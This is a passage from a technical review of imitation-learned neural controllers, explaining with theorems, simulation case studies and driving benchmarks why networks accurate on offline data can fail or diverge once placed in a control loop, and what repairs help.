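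A quadratic factor is tolerable because more data can reduce ε to compensate. But the result relies on scoring commands as right or wrong, and a learned force almost never equals the expert's force exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner with n noiseless samples of a function of bounded slope can reduce its typical error to about 1/n and still have no chance of being exactly right, which makes ε equal to 1 and the bound useless. Rounding the commands to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible but introduces rounding error. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the resulting deviations can accumulate without limit if the plant is not stable enough by itself.

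### Two plants with identical records

For continuous commands, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error in use can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effect of any disturbance on the plant dies away exponentially, both without a controller and under the expert's control. A learner can achieve an average error ε on the expert's states that shrinks steadily with more data. Yet for any learning method that returns a smooth policy depending only on the current state, possibly with noise unrelated to the state, some plant in their family of examples has an expected cost over H steps of at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ·ε. The factor 1.05ᴴ doubles about every 14 steps and reaches about 17,000 after 200. The bound stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can bend.

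The proof rests on two plants that the records cannot tell apart. With one choice of parameter, and with p and q as the two state variables, the plants are

Plant 1: p_next = 1.2p + 0.3q + u₁ and q_next = −0.3p + 0.6q + u₂

Plant 2: p_next = −0.95p + 0.3q + u₁ and q_next = 0.6q + u₂

The expert for plant 1 uses u₁ = −1.2p − 0.3q and u₂ = 0.3p. The expert for plant 2 uses u₁ = 0.95p − 0.3q and u₂ = 0. Under its own expert, each plant follows p_next = 0 and q_next = 0.6q. In runs that start with p = 0, p stays at zero and both experts give the commands u₁ = −0.3q and u₂ = 0, so the two sets of records are identical.

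A linear imitator that matches these records must use u₁ = ap − 0.3q, where a is a gain that the data do not determine. Each step then multiplies any deviation in p by 1.2 + a on plant 1 and by a − 0.95 on plant 2. Plant 1 is stable only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and plant 2 only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a stabilizes both. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, deviations grow by 7.5% per step on either plant, and an initial deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 96 steps. Sending no commands would be safe on both plants but would imitate the expert poorly.

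If this were the whole construction, p would stay at zero under the imitator too. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the runs in a separate region, where the expert follows a curved function that no finite number of samples determines exactly. The imitator's small error there moves p away from zero. Network C had a milder form of the same problem, since the records of the mass contained little information about the velocity gain, while the records here contain none about a.

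In simulations of the full construction, the cost in use rose during training while the validation loss fell.

The theorem shows that every such learning method fails in the worst case, on some member of a specially built family. It doesn't show that they fail on a typical machine. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know the plant. An engineer who knew which plant was in use could reject every value of a that destabilises it, just as the equation x'' = u + d is enough to reject C. The result also depends on restricting the policies to smooth functions of the current state alone. A controller that alternated between the two experts' formulas for u₁ would bring p to zero within two steps on either plant, after multiplying it by at most 2.15.

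Simchowitz and colleagues construct a second family of problems, in which the plant is unstable without a controller. On these problems, every method that learns only from the expert's runs can suffer an error that grows as 2ᴴ over a run of H steps, even if its policy is random, irregular or has a memory. The construction needs many state variables, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps.

They also prove that if the loop with the network in it is stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, then its extra cost is at most a constant times the network's error summed over the expert's run. A small validation error then implies good performance. But this result assumes that the learned loop is stable, which is what the engineer wanted to establish.

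### Playing several commands at a time

Action chunking is one way around the first theorem. The network reads the state once and predicts the next several commands, and the machine executes them all before the network reads the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that with long enough chunks, the squared error when the network is in control is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the plant and the policy.

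Chunking works because the network destabilises the loop by reacting to its own errors, and a plant that is stable by itself recovers while the network isn't reacting. Suppose the imitator ignores p and plays the next 20 commands that the expert would give for the current q. On plant 1, a deviation in p first grows to 1.6 times its original size, then shrinks to 0.93 times that size by the end of the chunk. On plant 2, it shrinks to 0.36 times its original size. Both loops are now stable, although no single-step linear imitator that matches the records could stabilise both. Chunks of 18 steps or fewer would be too short for plant 1.

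The theorem requires a plant that is stable without feedback, and the mass is not. Without feedback, a velocity error of 0.01 m/s never dies out on a frictionless track, so the mass would drift 0.2 m in 20 seconds. Robot arms often meet the condition, because the network only chooses target positions and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to them. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the gains of that inner controller affect the growth of the network's errors.

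Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, argue that chunking helps because it uses older observations, taken when less error had built up, and not because it executes commands without feedback. They consider plants and policies that don't magnify differences but needn't shrink them. In the worst case, each step keeps the existing deviation and the command adds an equal one, so the error grows as 2ᴴ over H steps. With chunks of k steps, k wrong commands each add a deviation equal to the original before the next reading, and the bound becomes (k+1)^(H/k). For H = 100, this is about 26 billion with k = 10 and 2,601 with k = 50, compared with about 10³⁰ for single steps. They prove the same bound for a controller that computes a new command at every step from an observation k steps old. On a benchmark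 of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, the delayed controllers did as well as chunked ones or better.

The two theorems are compatible. Zhang and colleagues avoid any growth with the length of the run by assuming that the plant shrinks deviations. Neither result justifies delay for a plant that depends on quick feedback, such as the mass.

Chunking may also work in practice only partly because it limits compounding error. Human demonstrators pause and hesitate in ways that the current state doesn't explain, and both chunked and delayed controllers can reproduce these pauses. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that the smallest dataset, with 100 demonstrations, was the only one where compounding errors significantly affected the best number of steps to execute.

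### Changing the records

For plants that are unstable by themselves, the second theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues rules out any remedy that uses only data from the expert's ordinary runs, so the data have to change. Their result for records spread out in every direction, mentioned earlier, covers such plants because it requires stability only under the expert's control. If both policies are smooth, the error in use grows at most in proportion to the length of the run.

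Zhang and colleagues reach a similar guarantee with a weaker requirement. They add random noise to the expert's commands as the machine executes them, but record the commands without the noise. The training data then include the expert's responses to disturbances. The noise doesn't have to move the plant in every direction, because it enters through the commands, as the network's errors do, and so moves the plant most in the directions where those errors would grow fastest. Half of the runs have no added noise, because in a nonlinear loop the noise shifts the average path, and a network trained only on shifted paths would keep a residual error. On the mixed data, the squared error in use is at most a constant times T/σ² times the squared validation error, where σ is the size of the noise. The proof assumes a smooth plant, a smooth expert and a σ below a limit set by that smoothness.

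For the mass, adding even the gentle 0.14 N test signal described earlier to half of the records in this way would raise A's MSE to 0.005 and C's to 0.011, while B's would stay at 0.0004. The scores would then rank the three networks correctly, as they did with abrupt target changes.

A different approach, Taylor series imitation learning (TaSIL), matches the expert's derivatives as well as its commands. Pfrommer, Zhang, Tu and Matni proposed it in 2022. For the mass, the derivative of the command with respect to velocity is −1.4 under the reference controller and +0.1 under C. That difference is visible in every record, including those taken at rest. But while an engineer can compute the derivatives from a formula, a human operator cannot supply them. Zhang and colleagues describe the method's requirements as exceedingly strong.

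### Asking the expert again

DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects the missing data by letting the network drive. Ross and colleagues first train a network on the expert's runs. They then run that network, ask the expert which command it would have given in each state the network reached, add these answers to the data, and retrain on everything. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the networks reach. In early rounds, the expert can take over part of the time so that a poor network doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.

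For right-or-wrong commands, they prove that after enough rounds at least one network in the sequence has an expected cost of at most

J(expert) + u·T·ε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the advantage over ordinary imitation disappears. For continuous commands, their analysis also bounds the average disagreement with the expert in the states the network itself visits, which ordinary validation error does not measure.

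DAgger would soon reveal the flaw in network C. As C's swings grew, DAgger would record high-speed states, where the reference controller's commands differ clearly from C's. With a velocity spread of 0.5 m/s and the same 0.1 N of noise in the recorded commands, a fit to 100 records would typically have an error of 0.02 in the velocity gain, instead of 1.0. But DAgger requires letting C control the mass, which is easy in a simulator and may be unacceptable on an aircraft. DAgger's guarantee is also an average over starting states, so a rare start from which the loop diverges barely affects it.

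## What happened when accurate networks were put in the loop?

Three simulation studies report both an offline score and a closed-loop result in enough detail to compare the two. In one the network is the controller, in another it is a virtual sensor, and in the third it corrects the output of a conventional controller. All three studies found networks that were accurate offline but failed in closed loop, and tried a repair.

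### An unstable flow

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues published the earliest of the three in 2021. Their plant is the unstable Burgers-type flow mentioned above, whose 64 state variables describe the flow at points along a line. They compared plain networks with networks that have a conventional controller built in. For each design, they trained 50 networks, ten at each training set size of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 optimal trajectories. The ten networks at each size had different random data and starting weights.

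Every network then had to pass two tests in the loop. The first, a local test, found the equilibrium nearest the target and checked that all eigenvalues there had negative real parts. The second simulated the system from 100 random states at the edge of the training region, continuing each run until it settled or reached a long time limit. If a single run failed to return to the target, the controller was considered unreliable.

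Plain networks needed a lot of data and a low test error before they were even locally stable. Lower error made stability more likely, but some very accurate plain networks still failed the 100-run test. This was true whether the network computed the command directly or estimated the remaining cost of reaching the target, from which the best command can be calculated.

The controller built into the other designs is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). To get one, an engineer approximates the plant near the target by a linear model, x' = Ax + Bu, with state and command both measured from their target values. The engineer then chooses two matrices, Q and R, which set the price of being off target and the price of effort. The LQR is the controller that minimises the total cost

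∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

It has the form u = −Kx, with K = R⁻¹BᵀP, where P solves the Riccati equation

Q + AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP = 0

For the mass on the track, weighting position error and force equally and velocity at zero gives K = (1, √2). The regulator is then u = −x − 1.41v, which is almost exactly the reference controller.

The design called u-QRnet adds a network N to the regulator's command:

û = σ(−Kx + N(x) − N(0))

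The function σ smoothly limits the command to what the actuators can deliver. The other new design, λ-QRnet, adds the network one step earlier. It estimates λ, the gradient of the lowest remaining cost, as

λ̂ = 2Px + N(x) − N(0)

and computes the command from that. If the command enters the plant's equations linearly and stays within its limits, the result is û = −½R⁻¹Bᵀλ̂, which reduces to −Kx when the network contributes nothing.

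As in the 2022 design described earlier, subtracting N(0) makes the target an equilibrium, but these two designs do not constrain the slopes. In the mass example, N = 1.51v would turn u-QRnet into network C. That would require N to cancel all of the regulator's damping, but N has little to learn near the target because the regulator's command is already close to optimal there. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues attribute the local stability they observed to the LQR's large gain and phase margins.

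All 50 u-QRnet controllers and all 50 λ-QRnet controllers stabilised the flow in every run, including those with poor test scores. An older design, QRnet, adds the regulator's cost function to the network but doesn't force the target to be an equilibrium, and 48 of its 50 controllers stabilised it in every run. Among the stable controllers, lower test error went with lower running cost, and most outperformed the LQR alone. The repair added little training time and reduced performance only slightly, but it requires a model of the plant accurate enough to design the regulator.

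Passing 100 runs is limited evidence, because a controller that fails from 3% of starting states has about a 5% chance of passing them all. The simulations also left out measurement noise, disturbances and delays, which Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues list for further testing.

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues introduced the designs with fixed slopes at the target in a 2022 follow-up, where performance depended heavily on the plant. The new designs again stabilised the Burgers-type flow in every run. The team also tested a simulated fixed-wing aircraft with 13 state variables and four commands, starting from almost any attitude and up to 150 m off its target altitude. Most plain networks failed there, even well-trained ones. Some had stable equilibria far from the target, which on a real aircraft would mean flying steadily at the wrong altitude or on the wrong course. The LQR alone also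 failed from some starting states. Designs that combined the LQR with a network did clearly better than the LQR or plain networks, but still had some difficulty despite their guaranteed local stability. In one example run, the LQR's cost was 36% above the optimum, compared with 1% for a combined controller.

### A virtual sensor in a turbulent flow

Friction between a surface and the turbulent fluid passing it accounts for a large share of the energy that vehicles and pipelines use. Opposition control reduces this friction by blowing and sucking fluid through the surface. At each point on the surface, the controller imposes a velocity equal and opposite to the one measured on a plane just above it, which weakens the vortices that cause much of the drag. But practical sensors sit on the surface, and the controller needs the velocity above it.

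Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Offline accuracy is not enough*, trained a recurrent network with 277,473 parameters to supply the missing measurement. The network takes the two components of friction stress on a 256 × 256 grid of wall points and estimates the velocity at the same number of points on the plane above. The training data came from about 5,000 control cycles of a simulated channel in which the ideal controller was given the true velocity. Each cycle lasts about one viscous time unit, the natural time scale of the flow next to the wall. The ideal controller reduced drag by 22.7%.

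On held-out data from this flow, the network's estimates had a correlation of 0.987 with the true velocity. When Cavallazzi and colleagues then let the controller use the estimates in place of the true values, the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five viscous time units and reached zero within 15 to 20. The simulation diverged soon afterwards, and the controller never delivered even a reduced but useful saving.

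The cause was partly visible in the offline data. Any velocity pattern can be split into waves of different lengths. The network reproduced the long waves almost perfectly, but the stresses on the wall contain little information about the shortest waves, so its predictions of those were unreliable and had slightly too much energy. Because short waves carry a negligible share of the flow's total energy, this excess barely changed the correlation or the training loss.

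In the loop, the wall moved the fluid according to the network's guesses. Viscosity could not remove the short waves within one control cycle, so they accumulated, and after ten cycles they had about a hundred times their original energy, while the long waves had hardly changed. The short waves disturbed the friction stresses, which are the network's inputs, so its estimates got worse and added more short waves to the flow. In the mass example, the fine ripple was also a tiny error with a large effect on stability, but the motion stayed within a centimetre of the target. Here, the turbulent flow amplified the error until the simulation broke down.

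The controlled flow also moved away from the training data. Coherence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well one signal predicts another at a given wavelength. Under ideal control, the coherence between the wall stresses and the velocity above was about 0.85 for the energetic waves. It fell to about 0.45 within a single cycle of less exact control, so the relation the network had learned no longer held in the flow it was helping to create.

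An engineer's natural response to unwanted high-frequency content is to filter it. Cavallazzi and colleagues tried an exponential moving average, which blends each new estimate with earlier ones:

w̄ₙ = β·w̄ₙ₋₁ + (1 − β)·ŵₙ

They made this comparison with simpler, linear estimators that had no memory. The unfiltered loop diverged after about 33 viscous time units. With the moving average it lasted about 66, but the estimates were less accurate throughout. A filter that removed short waves from each estimate gave a similar result. Averaging over time delays the command. With β = 0.9, for instance, a steadily changing signal arrives nine cycles late, by which time the vortex has moved. Judging the controllers only by how long they ran would have favored the ones with worse estimates.

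### Repairing the estimator

Two measures together made the loop work. The first acts on the network's output before it reaches the wall. A smooth filter removes waves shorter than a cutoff taken from the energy spectrum of the training flow. The remaining waves across the channel are then rescaled so that their energy matches that spectrum:

new amplitude = old amplitude · √(E_ref/E)

where E is the energy the network gives to waves of that length and E_ref is their energy under ideal control. If the network gives them four times too much energy, the rescaling halves their amplitude. The positions of the crests and troughs stay as the network estimated them.

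Over the first 200 viscous time units, the untreated network increased drag by 4.3%. The filter alone reduced drag by 16.8%, the rescaling alone by 17.9%, and both together by 21.6%. Cavallazzi and colleagues call the rescaling more important, but this isn't clear from their figures, since the filter alone gave the higher correlation with the true velocity (0.58 against 0.49). They also conclude that filtering only postpones failure, but they base this on the linear estimators. A well-chosen filter helped the recurrent network much more, at least over this short period.

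The treated loop no longer diverged, but its drag reduction averaged only 14.6% over 1,000 time units because the flow had drifted into a more turbulent state than any in the training data. The second measure was therefore to retrain the network on 1,000 cycles recorded from its own closed loop, using the simulation's true velocity as the target, and then to repeat this with the retrained network.

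| Training data | Average drag reduction over 1,000 time units | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal controller's flow | 14.6% | falls steadily |
| First network's closed loop | 21.0% | falls more slowly |
| Second network's closed loop | 19.7% | steady |
| (Ideal controller, no network) | 22.7% | steady |

The second network has the higher average, but its performance was still falling when the test ended, so the third is the better controller for a longer run. The third network's flow also resembles the ideally controlled flow in detail, with wall-stress fluctuations within about 1% of the ideal, although the velocity fluctuations above the wall are 11% too strong. The correlation between the wall's action and the velocity it opposes is 0.80 with this network in the loop and 0.95 with the ideal controller, while the network that failed within 20 time units had scored 0.987 offline.

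This procedure resembles DAgger, except that Cavallazzi and colleagues trained each new network only on data from the latest run, whereas DAgger also keeps all earlier data. They could collect that data only because the spectral treatment had already stopped the loop from diverging.

Cavallazzi and colleagues suggest that the method suits laboratory experiments, where only wall sensors are available. That is hard to accept as it stands, because retraining needs the true velocity above the wall, and the network is used because that measurement is missing. An experimenter would have to measure the velocity by other means during training, or retrain in a simulation and rely on it to match the real flow. The study covers one flow speed and does not test recovery from large disturbances. The test period of 1,000 viscous time units, about 5.4 turnovers of the largest eddies, is long enough to reveal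 a drift of the kind in the table but too short to support the paper's claim that the treated loop stays stable indefinitely.

### A joint that moved further than its data

The joint with nonlinear stiffness in Lippi's simulation, mentioned at the start, follows the equation

xₖ₊₁ = 1.05xₖ + 0.15xₖ³ + uₖ + wₖ

where x is the joint angle in radians, k counts time steps, u is the command and w is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which responds to the error and its rate of change, first made the joint follow a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3 for 150 steps. Lippi trained a network with eight hidden neurons on what the linear part of the model left unexplained in these records, froze its weights, and added it to the PD controller. The 64 divergences, out of 100 runs, came when the joint then had to follow much larger movements.

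The offline error of 0.0001 is weak evidence that the network had learned the stiffness. Lippi measured it on the same 150 samples used for training. At an angle of 0.3, the cubic term is 0.15 × 0.3³ = 0.004, about a sixth of the noise. A network that always output zero would have had a mean squared error of roughly 0.000005 on the cubic term over the sine wave, which is lower than 0.0001. At an angle of 2, the cubic term is 1.2, three hundred times as large as in the training data.

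Large movements are also hard for this plant without any network. With the target at zero, the PD controller subtracts 0.6x, which leaves 0.45x + 0.15x³ as the next angle of a joint at rest. This is smaller than x only up to about 1.9 radians. Beyond that the cubic term wins and the joint moves away, so near this boundary even a modest wrong command can lose the joint. (Lippi calls the plant a Duffing oscillator with hardening stiffness. A Duffing oscillator needs both a position and a velocity as its state, and a hardening spring pulls back harder as it stretches, while this cubic term pushes the joint away from zero.)

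Lippi interprets the divergences as evidence that a frozen network causes its own failure by changing the distribution of states. But the task also changed from small movements to large ones, which may have caused the divergences instead. Running the frozen network on the original small movements would have separated the two causes. In another comparison, Lippi replaced the ordinary fit with a method for removing the bias of closed-loop identification. The joint still followed the large movements poorly, with an amplitude error of 48%. But that method also learned only from small movements, so either cause could explain the result.

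Lippi's repair is to let the network keep learning while it controls the joint. After each step, the update

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − γ·∇L(θₖ)

changes the weights θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss L. The learning rate γ has an upper limit. If the loss is a simple parabola, L = ½cθ², each update multiplies θ by 1 − γc, so θ shrinks only if γ is below 2/c. Lippi proves a general version, in which c is the steepest curvature of the loss. The proof assumes that the joint settles quickly for any fixed set of weights, so that learning is slow compared with the motion. The 64 divergences with frozen weights show that this assumption did not hold in the experiment. Lippi acknowledges that neither the assumption nor the curvature can be checked for this plant, and limits the size of each update as a practical substitute.

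| Controller | Tracking MSE (36 runs) |
|---|---|
| PD only | 0.2037 |
| PD with frozen network | 0.1218 |
| PD with online learning | 0.0044 |
| Online learning, rate too low | 0.71 |
| Online learning, high rate without the limit on updates | 19.3 |

These averages cover only the 36 runs in which the frozen network did not diverge, which makes it look 40% better than the PD controller alone. If the other 64 runs had an average error of 1, the frozen network's average over all 100 runs would be about 0.68, more than three times the PD controller's figure. The averages also don't show how online learning performed in the 64 runs where the frozen network diverged, which is where it was most needed. The benefit of online learning also depends on tuning. Learning too slowly was worse than having no network, and learning fast without the limit gave a typical error of 4.4 radians, close to the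 simulation's 5-radian stop.

A classical adaptive controller, which uses no neural network and adjusts the gains of a linear formula as it runs, had a tracking MSE of 0.0062 on the same joint. Such controllers can represent the cubic stiffness, contrary to Lippi's argument, if the engineer knows the form of the nonlinearity and includes x³ among the terms with adjustable gains.

### Slopes, shifted data and the price of each repair

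| | Burgers-type flow | Turbulent channel | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline result | some failing networks among the very accurate | correlation 0.987 | MSE 0.0001, on training data |
| In the loop | at least one of 100 runs fails | diverges after about 20 time units | 64 of 100 runs diverge |
| Repair | built-in LQR | spectral treatment, two retrainings | online learning |
| Result | all 100 repaired networks pass | 19.7% drag reduction, ideal 22.7% | tracking MSE 0.0044 in 36 runs |
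| What the repair needs | a model of the plant near the target | the ideal flow's spectrum and the true velocity | a well-tuned rate and weights that keep changing |

In the Burgers-type flow, wrong slopes explain the failures of the networks whose equilibrium was unstable. They don't obviously explain why other networks followed the optimal path for a while and then left it. The LQR fixes behaviour near the target, yet it also helped when the system started at the edge of the training region. In 2022, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues still listed the reason accurate networks fail as an open question.

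The turbulent channel case best separates the causes of failure, because its two repairs addressed different problems. The spectral treatment stopped small errors from growing without changing the network's weights, which shows that amplification by the loop caused the rapid collapse. Performance still declined slowly as the flow moved away from the training data. Retraining removed most of this decline, as one would expect if distribution shift caused it.

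Distribution shift was also the main problem in the joint, but most of it came from the new task. An engineer could have prevented much of it by recording larger movements, or by not using the network outside the range of its data. Online learning avoids the need for such recordings, but it keeps changing the controller, so a test or proof for one set of weights may not hold for the next.

### Results on hardware

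Experiments on real machines support parts of this picture, though none repeats it exactly. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (2017), Pan, Cheng and colleagues trained a network to drive a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track at an average of about 6 m/s. The network learned to imitate a model predictive controller that used position and motion sensors worth more than $6,000, but the network itself had only a camera and wheel-speed sensors, together worth less than $500. Networks retrained with DAgger generalised better than those trained only on the controller's driving.

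Installing expensive sensors for training and removing them afterwards, as was done with the car, is also one way to obtain the right answers that would not be available in a real turbulent flow. But letting a partly trained network drive risks a crash, and Pan and colleagues note that one bad decision can mean weeks of repairs. To prevent crashes at speed, they gave a separate safety controller priority over both the network and the expert.

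Engineers can avoid much of that risk by retraining in simulation. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) do so for a Furuta pendulum, which a motor must swing upright by turning a horizontal arm. Their expert computes the fastest way to do this, but it produces only 1.4 commands per second, so running it for every state would be slow. They give the network a second output that estimates the time left until the pendulum reaches its target. If the network is controlling well, this estimate should fall by one millisecond with every one-millisecond step. Where it stalls or rises, they run the expert to get the right commands and add them to the training data. The method matched DAgger's performance with less than half the data and in about a third of the training time.

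The resulting network outputs 1,000 commands per second and swings up the real pendulum along nearly the same path as the expert's solution. De Baecke and colleagues pair it with a conventional controller that corrects for differences between the simulated and real pendulum, and a filter that keeps the commands within safe limits. The hardware result is therefore evidence for the combined system rather than the network alone.

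The closest hardware counterpart to the three simulations is a power converter, which changes one DC voltage into another. In *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting*, Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to imitate a predictive controller that updates its command 50,000 times a second. Networks trained only on records of the converter in operation could not keep it within its limits. One would expect this failure from such narrow data, but Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues report no offline scores for these networks, so we don't know how accurate they seemed before they were put in the loop.

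Networks trained on a million states sampled from the whole operating range did control the converter. Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues trained one version with equal weight on every state and another with more weight on states resembling the recorded ones. With a load connected, the weighted network followed the target voltage more closely, even though its average error over the whole range was larger. They then replaced the converter's inductance with one about 20% smaller, without updating any of the controllers to match. The original predictive controller and the weighted network still performed adequately, while the equally weighted network overshot more and oscillated.

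All the recorded states came from a converter with a resistor attached to its output. When Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues disconnected the resistor, the weighted network held the voltage noticeably off target. The error disappeared when they reconnected it.

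## Can offline scores at least tell the better controller from the worse?

A developer who trains a dozen networks usually keeps the one with the lowest validation error. This works if networks with lower errors tend to do better in the loop, even if a low error doesn't guarantee stability. The evidence so far is mixed. On the track, the best of the three networks had the highest validation error, while in the Burgers-type flow more accurate networks were more often stable. Researchers have to score many networks offline and then run every one of them in the loop to find out how reliable the habit is.

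### Fourteen networks in a collapsing star

*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) directly tests whether a network's accuracy on recorded inputs predicts how long it lasts on inputs it has influenced, though its loop contains no controller. In a simulation of a collapsing star, a network replaces the routine that computes how neutrinos and matter exchange energy. At every time step it computes a new state for each grid cell, and the simulation continues from that state, so the network's outputs shape its later inputs, as in a control loop. But nothing in this loop steers the state back towards a target, so errors have more room to grow than they would around a well-damped machine.

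Thümmler and Kuroda counted the steps each network survived before the simulation reached an impossible state and stopped. They compared survival with offline error by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Rank the networks by one measure, rank them again by the other, and let d be the difference between a network's two ranks. For n networks without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is +1 if the two orders agree, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If low error went with long survival, ρ would be close to −1. For 14 networks scored on the same held-out data, it was +0.73, so the networks with larger errors tended to last longer.

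That figure mostly reflects a difference between two groups of networks, one trained only on the dense core of the star and the other on cells from its whole radius. In a comparison of five networks from each group, the core networks survived a median of 75 steps and the whole-radius networks 21. The core networks also had much larger errors on the common test data (0.150 against 0.023 for one of the predicted quantities), because those data included regions absent from their training data. When Thümmler and Kuroda controlled for the group, the correlation fell to −0.04. Fourteen networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation within the groups, but a strong one is unlikely.

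In two pairs of networks, the one with the slightly lower error survived longer, but the difference in error did not indicate how much longer. Two checkpoints (saved versions) of one network survived 56 and 397 steps, although their errors differed by only 2.95%. In the other pair, the errors differed by 0.85% and the networks survived 326 and 389 steps. Thümmler and Kuroda themselves call two pairs an anecdote.

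They also ran a single network through two pieces of software that round numbers differently. On each call, the outputs agreed to about 15 decimal places. One run passed 2,000 steps, while the other stopped at step 293 every time they repeated it. No validation set could distinguish the two runs, since the weights are identical. This makes the solver loop a harsh test, because some of the variation in survival comes from rounding, and no offline score could predict that part. A control loop that returns strongly to its equilibrium would damp out such differences.

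### Steering errors and crashes

Researchers have made this comparison most often for driving, where the loop does contain a controller. In an early study, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, saved each at several points in training, and recorded how many of 25 trips it completed. In an unfamiliar town, the Pearson correlation between steering MSE and success rate had a magnitude of only 0.39, so MSE accounted for about 15% of the variation in success.

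Codevilla and colleagues had first discarded the half of the networks with the worst offline scores. Their figure therefore applies to the choice among reasonably accurate networks, and is weak evidence about whether MSE can weed out poor ones.

Changing the validation data helped more than changing the formula. The correlation of 0.39 came from images taken by a forward-facing camera while an expert drove. Adding disturbances to the expert's steering raised it to 0.54. Using images from two more cameras, which pointed 30 degrees to either side, raised it to 0.77. A side camera's view resembles the forward view from a car that has turned off course, so these images test whether the network would steer back.

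With the original data, the average absolute error reached 0.61, perhaps because squaring gives a few large errors so much weight. Another measure, which counted how often the steering error exceeded a set fraction of the correct angle, reached 0.64. To imitate a developer's choices, Codevilla and colleagues then varied one training option at a time, such as the amount of data, and checked in two towns whether the network with the best offline score also drove best. The relative measure picked the best driver in 10 of 12 cases and MSE in 6. Picking at random would have succeeded in 4 or 5.

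Two of the networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The second drove well on straight roads but turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A turn takes up few frames of a recording, so a mistake there barely changes the average error.

### Scoring the plan instead of the distance

Many newer driving systems output a planned path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. The traditional offline score is the displacement error, the distance in metres between the planned path and the one the recorded driver took. It penalises a plan for differing from the recording even if the plan is equally safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one reason offline and closed-loop scores disagree.

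Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems tested both offline and in the loop. For seven of them, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score in the loop, but the values in their own table give −0.14. Neither is distinguishable from zero. The negative correlation comes from one system, which had by far the largest error and the lowest driving score. Among the other six, the correlation is +0.37, meaning that systems with larger errors tended to score higher.

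Wang and colleagues then turned to NAVSIM, a benchmark that asks each system for one four-second plan from recorded sensor data and checks what would happen if the car followed it. The other road users move as they did in the recording. The score is

(no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5·time to collision + 2·comfort + 5·progress)/12

Here "time to collision" rewards keeping a safe distance in time from other road users. The closed-loop results come from Bench2Drive, which runs 220 simulated routes with traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. Eight systems had both scores:

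| System | NAVSIM score (rank) | Driving score in the loop (rank) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) | 2 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) | 0 |

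The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. Of the 28 possible pairs of systems, 25 are in the same order on both benchmarks.

Eight systems are enough to show that the agreement is probably not luck, since unrelated rankings would give a correlation this strong only about once in 500 times. The strength of the correlation is still uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.98. A single system's driving score can also vary by about 5 points between runs, which is more than the gap between some adjacent systems in the table.

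SafeDrive is the clearest exception. Wang and colleagues blame its caution, which earns high safety scores offline but is penalized as slow driving in the loop, but this explanation doesn't fit their data well. SafeDrive scores higher offline than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on progress as well as safety, yet both drive better in the loop. Wang and colleagues also say that the version of Bench2Drive behind these figures reports slow driving separately instead of lowering the driving score for it. No reweighting of the NAVSIM components could correct the order, because SafeDrive beats both systems on every component where their scores differ.

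The correlation also depends on which systems are compared. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three more systems with both scores. One, EvaDrive, has a NAVSIM score of 94.9, higher than any in the table, but a driving score of only 65.0. Adding all three lowers ρ to 0.63, though that figure is rough because nobody has checked that each of the three used the same configuration on both benchmarks. Yang and colleagues also note that NAVSIM scores now lie close together and that developers use the score as a training reward. A network can then raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the formula, without driving any better.

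### An offline error that was partly informative

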